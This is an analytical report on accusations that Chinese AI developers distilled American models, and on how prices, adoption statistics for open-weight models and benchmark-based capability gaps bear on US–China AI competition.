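Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network of proxies, which pass on requests while hiding who sent them, ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese developers and reported much larger numbers for some of them.

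| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
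| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day during its two weeks, about half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Anthropic's earlier counts are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, but it can see account records that outsiders can't, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

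Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, some customers who thought a cheap Chinese model was good enough were judging answers from a more expensive American one. The forwarding wouldn't affect tests in which an independent host ran Kimi's published weights.

The American government goes further than Anthropic. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

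In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and described distillation as the core of those companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

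Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used those two for later versions, but they can't have contributed to the R1 it released in January 2025.

The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, a different Claude model, and describes an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence.

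### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies badly wanted the data, but they don't measure how much their models improved. The invented figure of 300 billion tokens for Alibaba would be less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion tokens on which, according to the USCC, it trained Qwen3-Max. Volume isn't a good measure of value either, because a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

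In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on frontier models' outputs is a very efficient way to start developing a new model's reasoning, but argues that distillation is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Graylin finds it hard to believe that most of China's advances are stolen, because researchers there publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. This is a fair reply to the claim that Chinese companies can only copy, but it is weaker against the claim that copying made their progress cheaper, because talented engineers would also get the most out of distilled data.

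Graylin also says that most or all AI developers distil from one another, including within the United States. American companies can detect when Chinese companies distil their models through a paid interface, but a Chinese company can't see what others do with a model they have downloaded, so the public evidence would be one-sided. This argument doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts, which developers don't need when they can download a model's weights.

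In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its V4 model, but thought that Moonshot and MiniMax had made much broader use of Claude. He was responding to the February figures. DeepSeek's July campaign was about 80 times larger, although it is mainly relevant to whatever DeepSeek was training by then.

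In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu complains that people turned an accusation against three companies into a story about the whole country. By September, seven companies had been accused, which weakens his objection, though China has many other developers.

Lambert also points out in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. They may even be easier to distill, because developers can modify them. Training on a Chinese model that had been distilled from Claude would still pass on some of Claude's abilities, but it would make the original source harder to trace and cutting off access to Claude less effective.

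Benchmark scores can't show how much of the Chinese models' improvement came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering, as SCSP acknowledges. SCSP estimates that the models' deficit on an index compiled by Epoch AI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The intelligence agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling heavily during that last period. Distillation may still have helped, since the deficit might otherwise have grown further.

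Only the developers could directly test how much distillation helped, by training the same model with and without the distilled data. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments distillation improved models significantly with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it doesn't say how large the gain was. Distillation probably saved several Chinese developers substantial time and money, particularly in reasoning and coding, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause of low prices. After training, a distilled model costs as much to run as any other model of the same design.

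### Subsidies and losses

State support affects both training and running costs. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20 to 50 percent of the cost of renting computing power for training. A developer that qualified for vouchers on $200 million of computing power would save $40 million to $100 million. The vouchers could keep a young company in business, but they wouldn't make each answer cheaper to generate.

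Cheap electricity would make models less expensive to run in China. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). But chips account for most of the cost of AI computing. If electricity made up 10 percent of a data centre's costs, halving the bill would reduce the total by 5 percent. The USCC also says the Chinese government subsidises customers' use of models. The subsidies could lower what Chinese customers pay by much more, but wouldn't by themselves explain a low price for an American customer.

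The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. It described this as part of a deliberate effort to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. But a company can lose money without selling its tokens below cost, because its spending on the next model can exceed its profit from the current one.

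A company may also have commercial reasons to give up profit on its models. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and rents computing power to the people who use them. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the AI part of that growth to developers building on Qwen. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its models free for a limited time to attract foreign programmers whose conversations it could replay through Claude to produce training data.

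Prices at independent hosts can help show whether Chinese developers sell below cost. An American host receives no Chinese electricity subsidy, so if it can match a Chinese developer's price and still make a profit, that price can't depend on subsidies for running the model. Most of K3's first hosts matched Moonshot's price, which suggests that Moonshot wasn't selling far below cost, but a host might also accept temporary losses to win customers. For the cheapest models, such as V4 Flash, the accounts that would show whether they are sold below cost aren't public.

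### What a customer saves

A customer can benefit from the discount without giving up American models entirely, by sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Suppose a company uses 10 billion input tokens a month. At the August prices, processing them all would cost $50,000 with GPT-5.5 and $1,400 with V4 Flash. If the company sends 80 percent of the tokens to V4 Flash and the rest to GPT-5.5, it pays $1,120 plus $10,000. The total of $11,120 is about 78 percent less than the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone.

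A further price cut by DeepSeek would now hardly matter, because almost all of the remaining bill is for tokens that still go to GPT-5.5. Even if V4 Flash were free, the company using both models would save only 80 percent. Its savings depend much more on how much of the work V4 Flash can handle than on the model's price. In this example, OpenAI loses $40,000 a month, while whoever hosts V4 Flash gains only $1,120.

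The example leaves out output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens. Adding 1 billion of them at July prices brings the monthly bill for GPT-5.6 Sol to $80,000. Sending 80 percent of all tokens to GLM-5.2 would reduce the bill to $30,720, a saving of 62 percent. Sending them to Kimi K3 instead would reduce it to $52,000, a saving of 35 percent.

These calculations assume that both models use the same number of tokens for a task. GLM-5.2 had a lower blended price than Grok 4.5 in July, at $2.15 per million tokens against $3.00, but it cost more to run through the full test suite in Taboga's comparison.

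When the price difference is very large, extra tokens add less to the bill than failed work does. If V4 Flash used twice as many tokens in the first example, the total would rise to only $12,240. But if 10 percent of its work failed and the company had to repeat it on GPT-5.5, the total would be $15,120 and the saving would fall to 70 percent.

Failures that nobody notices immediately can cost far more. Suppose the 10 billion tokens represent a million tasks of 10,000 tokens each. Sending 800,000 of them to V4 Flash saves slightly less than 5 cents per task. If the cheaper model makes one extra mistake in every hundred tasks, and each mistake takes $5 of an employee's time to fix, the mistakes cancel out the saving. A company processing insurance claims will probably care about such a mistake, but one sorting photographs may not.

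Renting hardware to run K3 isn't necessarily cheaper either. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost about $93,000 a month at an assumed $2 an hour each. At July prices, $45,000 would buy 10 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens of K3. Self-hosting would save money only with much heavier use, although some companies would pay extra to keep their data on their own systems.

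American competitors are also bringing prices down. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that, as a coding agent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. Cost per task is a more useful comparison than token prices because it accounts for how many tokens each model needed.

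If the company in the first example replaced GPT-5.5 with a similar American model at half the cost, it would pay $25,000 a month without using any Chinese model. Sending 80 percent of the work to V4 Flash would then save $18,880 a month instead of $38,880. The percentage saved would barely change, but the company would save about half as much money for the same work of testing a second model, building the routing system and dealing with its mistakes.

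## How widely Chinese open-weight models are used

When a company moves work from GPT-5.5 to a Chinese model on its own servers, OpenAI loses a sale and no other developer gains one. Nobody has a full count of these switches, so researchers rely mainly on downloads, adapted versions of each model, and traffic through a few platforms that publish rankings. Chinese models have gained ground by all of these measures, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the method.

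### Downloads

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main public library of AI models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and several other institutions, analysed the company's records from June 2020 to August 2025. Over the full period, American models received 27.5 percent of downloads and Chinese models 6.3 percent. Among models created in the last year of that period, Chinese models received 17.1 percent of downloads and American models 15.8 percent.

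In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 percent in its spring report. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the figure covers February 2025 to February 2026, and the American share was 36.5 percent.

The two periods overlap by about half a year, so China's share can't have more than doubled in six months. Most of the difference probably comes from how downloads were counted. Longpre and colleagues counted no more than one download per user per day and seem to have credited each download to whoever uploaded the file. Volunteers and small companies often compress a well-known model, or convert it to run on a laptop, and upload the result under their own names. One of these accounts, LM Studio's community page, had 16.4 percent of downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Individuals and international groups together had 57.6 percent,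 although many of their files were adaptations of Chinese or American models.

The same project runs a public dashboard that doesn't remove repeated downloads. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table for 2025 that gives China 44.2 percent of downloads, the United States 27.9 percent, and individuals and international groups only 21.1 percent. The table covers about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, whereas the researchers counted 2.2 billion in more than five years after removing repeats. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also used the dashboard and put the Chinese share at over 45 percent. Hugging Face doesn't explain in the text of its spring report how it calculated 41 percent, but the figure is close enough to the dashboard's to suggest that it also includes repeats.

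*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids the problem of volunteer uploads by tracking about 1,500 language models from established developers. It counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models from November 2023 to March 2026, compared with 723 million of American models and 163 million of European ones. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025.

| Count | Period | China | United States | China's share of the two countries' total |
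|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Dashboard, from The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 36% | 61% |

The last column varies much less than the Chinese share. China leads the United States on all four counts, but always by less than two to one. American models were also gaining users in absolute terms. Lambert and Brand found that cumulative downloads of American models quadrupled in the year to March 2026, while those of Chinese models rose almost twelvefold.

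Hugging Face published newer figures for individual developers in a summer report on 14 August. Alibaba's Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on the site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (Wang, 2026), an article on a Chinese state-run news site. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion in six months. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares that claim with Hugging Face's counts for the two American companies, which makes Qwen's lead over Google look like seven to one. Alibaba's total probably includes other sites, such as the Chinese library ModelScope, and the ratio on Hugging Face alone was about five to one.

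*Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) still quoted the 41 percent figure as the current share in August, after the period it describes had ended. *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, announced a dashboard that allows a newer comparison, with ATOM counts by country and developer updated every day.

### Why downloads are a poor measure of use

A download is any request for a model's files, including one from a computer program. Software teams often test their code automatically whenever someone changes it, and the test may fetch a small model each time. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. But a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. Lambert and Brand point out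 that this may count as a single download.

Both errors favour small models. Tencent Tech's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* ("American open models have spent seven months copying China's homework") gives the summer report's breakdown by size. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 percent. Besides chatbots, the breakdown includes many older models that classify text or images, and a lot of those are American.

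The pattern is less extreme among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, where models under 10 billion parameters have about three-quarters of downloads. But small models still determine which developer leads in downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the open models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

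A model of that size can label documents or improve a search engine, but it can't do the programming work that companies buy from Anthropic. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and does compete with Claude and GPT, belongs to the group with 1 percent of downloads. China's lead in downloads therefore comes mostly from models that compete very little with Claude or GPT.

Lambert and Brand also compared models of similar size. In their lists from May 2026, Chinese models had the most lifetime downloads in the two smallest size classes and in the largest, above 250 billion parameters. American models came first in the four classes in between. Lifetime totals favour older models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, released in 2025, led two of those four classes.

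To correct for age as well, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same number of days after release. A score above 1 means the model was downloaded more than the tenth-ranked model had been at the same age. The larger GPT-OSS model scored about 20 after six months. Among Chinese models, GLM-5 also scored about 20 after one month and Kimi K2.5 nearly 10 after three, but DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 never reached 1. Developers seem willing to use American open-weight models when a good one exists at the size they need.

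### Models built on Chinese models

A derivative model is an existing model that someone has trained further, compressed or otherwise adapted. Making one takes more effort than downloading a file, so derivatives should be better evidence than downloads that developers are working with a model.

Hugging Face had 151,448 Qwen derivatives, according to the summer report quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had, while Google's had 82,506. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to Phoenix Tech's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) ("Chinese models lead global open-source AI"), which summarises Hugging Face's fall report.

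Alibaba claims that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted about 113,000 in March by its usual method. Much of the difference may come from how derivatives are defined, since Hugging Face counted more than 200,000 when it included every model whose page carried a Qwen tag.

Lambert and Brand count derivatives more strictly, excluding models with five or fewer downloads and files merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By their count, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Qwen alone had 69 percent, so by this measure the Chinese lead that commentators describe is almost entirely one company's.

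Tencent Tech reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. The few original American models of that size included Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large.

The count is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes models that a company has only compressed or converted. The two most active publishers of new models were the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, with more than 200 each, and many of their releases show how well a model runs on their chips. AMD published many converted versions of very large models but no original of that size. A chipmaker that converts a Chinese model is trying to sell chips, and its own staff may use Claude heavily.

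Cursor is a better example of a lost sale, since it sells its Composer model to programmers who might otherwise pay for Claude or GPT. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert describes large Chinese models as crucial for many American startups that want to train their own specialised models, but he doesn't say how many startups that is.

Many derivatives have almost no users. The summer report found that 85.6 percent of all models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5 percent of models accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. AI agents also set up about one in seven new repositories on the site in September 2026, counting datasets and small applications as well as models.

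### Tokens, requests and revenue

Token counts measure use more directly than downloads do, but few companies publish them. The best-known source is OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can use models from many developers with one account. Long's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* ("At 41 percent, Chinese open models overtake America's in downloads") reports that in mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers, and Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that Chinese developers' models account for more than half of all use on the platform, and that DeepSeek alone handles 3 trillion tokens a day.

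Lambert and Brand give an even higher share for January 2026, 72.7 percent, but they calculated it from only the ten most popular open models, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini. The figure is good evidence that Chinese models had displaced Meta's among users of open models, but it doesn't show how many people had switched from closed ones.

OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to compare prices and change models often, so cheap models are likely to do well there. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it. They found that its selection of models and its user base were limited, and that its figures favoured models that customers couldn't easily buy elsewhere. A bank with an Anthropic contract has no reason to use OpenRouter. The rankings also leave out ChatGPT subscribers and companies that run Qwen on their own hardware, so they miss large numbers of users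 of both US and Chinese models.

OpenRouter is also small compared with the main American developers. Sacra puts its business at $140 million a year and its fee at roughly 5 percent of what customers spend. If the $140 million is income from that fee, customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through the platform. Anthropic alone was taking in money at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

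Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has a different group of customers. Long reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel in June 2026. That share includes American and European models, so the Chinese share must be lower. Requests also range from a one-line question to an hour of programming, and Long writes that closed models were increasingly handling the expensive work.

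OpenRouter's rankings and Vercel's share measure tokens and requests, and shares of revenue can be very different. If Chinese and American models each processed half the tokens on a platform, at the July prices of GLM-5.2 ($2.15 per million tokens) and GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.25), the Chinese models would account for 16 percent of revenue. At the August input prices of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, they would account for less than 3 percent.

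American developers may have lost substantial sales even though Chinese models earn only a small share of revenue. If all the work done by Chinese models in the first example had gone to GPT-5.6 Sol instead, OpenAI's sales on the platform would have doubled. But some of that work was done only because Chinese models are cheap, and some would have gone to a less expensive American model. Long notes that Anthropic's prices per million output tokens ranged from $5 for Haiku 4.5 to $50 for its most expensive model. A customer can therefore cut its bill sharply by switching to a cheaper Anthropic model.

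The bank UBS estimated in June that about 60 percent of businesses had limited their AI spending, mostly by restricting how many tokens employees could use. It described routing tasks between cheap and expensive models as another main method. This is stronger evidence that customers want cheaper models than that they want Chinese ones.

The fall report has later evidence from OpenRouter, where Phoenix Tech says the newest DeepSeek and GLM models together received about a fifth of the relevant requests, apparently those connected with AI agents. Agents use many tokens and do the kind of programming work that brings Anthropic much of its income, so this fifth may matter more commercially than a much larger share of downloads.

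### What three American companies told Congress

The most detailed public evidence of individual companies' use of Chinese models comes from an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China began in April 2026. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

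Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Cheap models should be most attractive for routine, large-scale work like this.

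Airbnb's summaries may not be worth much to an American developer, though. If each one uses 4,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, 250,000 summaries would cost $7,250 a day at the July prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $2.6 million a year. Anthropic took in that yearly amount roughly every twenty minutes in the third quarter. Thousands of companies would have to make the same choice as Airbnb before American developers lost a serious amount of revenue from summaries like these.

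DoorDash had experimented more widely. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. That threshold is low. Total spending could have been as little as $125,000, so the models could have been anything from a series of small projects to a central part of the business.

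DoorDash also estimated that it would need six months to replace one of the models. The committees see this as a sign of dependence, and they titled their press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). However, the estimate applies to a single model embedded in a larger system. Replacing an American model in the same position would also take time, as it would for customers who have built Claude Code into their software systems. The estimate is good evidence that switching models takes a long time, but not that Chinese models are unusually hard to replace.

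Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. Sales figures for Alibaba or DeepSeek would therefore not reflect either company's use of their models, and download counts would add little information.

Use is still harder to trace when a model passes through several companies. A developer can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. A company that buys the product may then report in good faith that it uses no Chinese AI. Asking that company what it has downloaded would miss these cases, so investigators would also have to ask its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn.

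The three cases make the committees' conclusion that such use is widespread believable, but they can't show how widespread it is, because the committees selected the companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive". A survey of randomly chosen companies would give a much better estimate, although it would still miss companies that don't know the products they buy contain Chinese models.

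### Africa and Asia

Many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because of practical needs such as affordability and control, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), an article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Munga argues that these developers would choose American models if those met the same needs.

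The Ugandan language model Sunflower supports this view. Its developer built it on Qwen 3, but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 and needed less computing power to run. The developer could also put them on phones and train them to handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well. One project is weak evidence about a continent, but it shows that a developer who starts with a Chinese model can switch to an American one for a new project. It also shows that the most capable models matter little to some users. A system that has to run on an inexpensive phone can't use Kimi K3, and its developer probably wouldn't have paid for Claude.

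Rai reports that Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. These customers pay Alibaba for computing, while Airbnb runs Qwen models on American servers and pays Alibaba nothing. A Qwen user in Jakarta may therefore be worth more to Alibaba than one in San Francisco, a difference that can't be seen in download counts.

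Some Asian governments are trying to avoid relying on either the United States or China. South Korea started a national programme in mid-2025 to support models from LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage, and three Korean models trended on Hugging Face at the same time in February 2026. Hugging Face says language is part of the appeal of local models, and reports that people generally use models from their own region most.

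That tendency complicates the global totals, which count downloads by the developer's country, not the user's. Chinese users presumably account for a substantial part of the 41 percent. The published shares don't separate Chinese users from users elsewhere, so they don't show how much of China's lead comes from foreign users.

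## Whether the most capable or the most used models decide leadership

The CSIS argument, as reconstructed earlier, depends on some link between having the most popular models and leading in AI. Commentators disagree about how strong that link is, and even a complete count of users wouldn't show whether it exists.

Few of them, if any, were answering CSIS. Searches by title, author and main claim found no direct reply to Williams as of early December 2026, though they could have missed a newsletter or podcast. The articles closest in date belong to a wider debate. Six days before the commentary, The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) similarly argued that Chinese open-weight models were undermining the bet behind the roughly $700 billion that American companies would spend on AI infrastructure that year. Three days after the commentary, Osaji contrasted the Chinese and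 American strategies, but linked to a different CSIS page, a general guide to Chinese models. Hedlin followed a week later with an article on safety. Both wrote with Xi Jinping's 24 September visit to the White House in mind, and that visit probably did more than CSIS to prompt their articles.

### Measuring the capability gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the capability gap in months, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as an open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time, unlike the firm's better-known Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version to version.

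Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scored 337 on the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days since. The gap grows by a day each day until one does and then drops, so two people using the same data can report quite different figures.

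The lag at release hasn't fallen steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The gap also depends on the start date and index chosen. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights. Counted from then, the gap was 52 days. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By that measure, Fable 5.1 had never matched K3.1 Pro, so the count would have to start from another model.

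For an American developer, the lag at release is roughly the L in the payback condition, the time before customers can get a comparable open-weight model. In the invented example with a $3 billion training cost and an extra profit of $400 million a month, a lead of 64 days would bring in only about $840 million. The developer would depend on customers staying long after the lead ended. Customers had little reason to switch quickly to K3.1 Pro, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

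Estimates of the open-weight lag are longer for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's capability index made up of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

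In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

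| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | general ability | the best available since January 2026 | four months on average |
| AISI | short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | four months |
| AISI | long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | almost seven months |
| Barry | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | six to seven months |

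### Why the estimates differ

Timing explains part of the difference. AISI published its results before K3's weights were available, and Epoch published its October figure before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's. A cybersecurity test of K3.1 Pro might show a shorter gap, but its general scores can't establish that. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results.

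Task length also seems to matter. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall on them because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan for that many steps. Trouble keeping to a plan would matter more to the CSIS argument, since businesses also pay for long programming and office tasks.

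Another reason is that developers can train on published test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. This suggests that public scores overstate the abilities of open models more than those of closed ones, although the private benchmarks may also measure different skills.

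Old tests can make a trailing model look closer to the leader than it is. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on tests from their own period, with the best result of each period set to 100. On this scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to GPT-4o's 95.5. But when an open model catches up on one period's tests, developers of closed models may already be working on harder problems that those tests don't include.

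All these comparisons leave out models that developers haven't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google, for example, gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October, so counting from the public release misses 13 days and any time Google spent testing the model internally. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, so the true gap is wider than the published one only if American developers keep their models private for longer.

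An unreleased model wins no customers, so it has little effect on the commercial contest with Kimi. But its developer can use it for research, and a government with access could use it to find security flaws. The published gap could be badly misleading for those purposes.

### The case that use decides

JPMorganChase describes two theories of how countries win the AI competition. The American strategy focuses on having the most capable models, while China's focuses increasingly on deployment, through cheap, "good enough" open models at home and exports of Chinese technology abroad.

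The second theory starts from the claim that most tasks don't need the best model. AISI's cost figures give this claim some support. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A customer with only such tasks would be wasting money on Claude. But these comparisons leave out tasks that only one of the models could solve reliably, and customers would pay most for help with those.

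The other part of the theory is that widespread use gives a country influence. In Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, Schiffer argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to train a frontier model. Many also can't afford to depend on closed ones, so they will adapt open models to their own languages and laws and build public services on them. The country that supplies these models will earn commercial returns and gain lasting influence over security and technical standards. Schiffer would judge American policy by whether engineers, companies and allied governments want to join the American technology ecosystem rather than by whether China can copy a particular model. He acknowledges that downloads alone don't amount to products, revenue or business use.

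Osaji puts more weight on the Chinese state. In his account, the government lowers the cost of computing at home by controlling where companies build data centres and pooling their spare capacity, then promotes the resulting models through diplomacy. In September 2024 it announced a foreign ministry programme to share open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries. Provinces without strong AI industries have focused on using AI to build international ties.

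Munga also describes a second race, for deployment, but from the customer's side. She thinks African developers who use Qwen are choosing a product and shouldn't be counted as siding with China.

Chan makes a broader version of the argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He says Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", or putting AI into phones, cars and robots. They give models away to attract developers, then try to sell those developers support and related services. American companies are more concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and Chan fears that the United States could draw the rest of its economy into a "giant, risky bet on AGI". Chan (2026) told a House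 committee in April that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for AGI.

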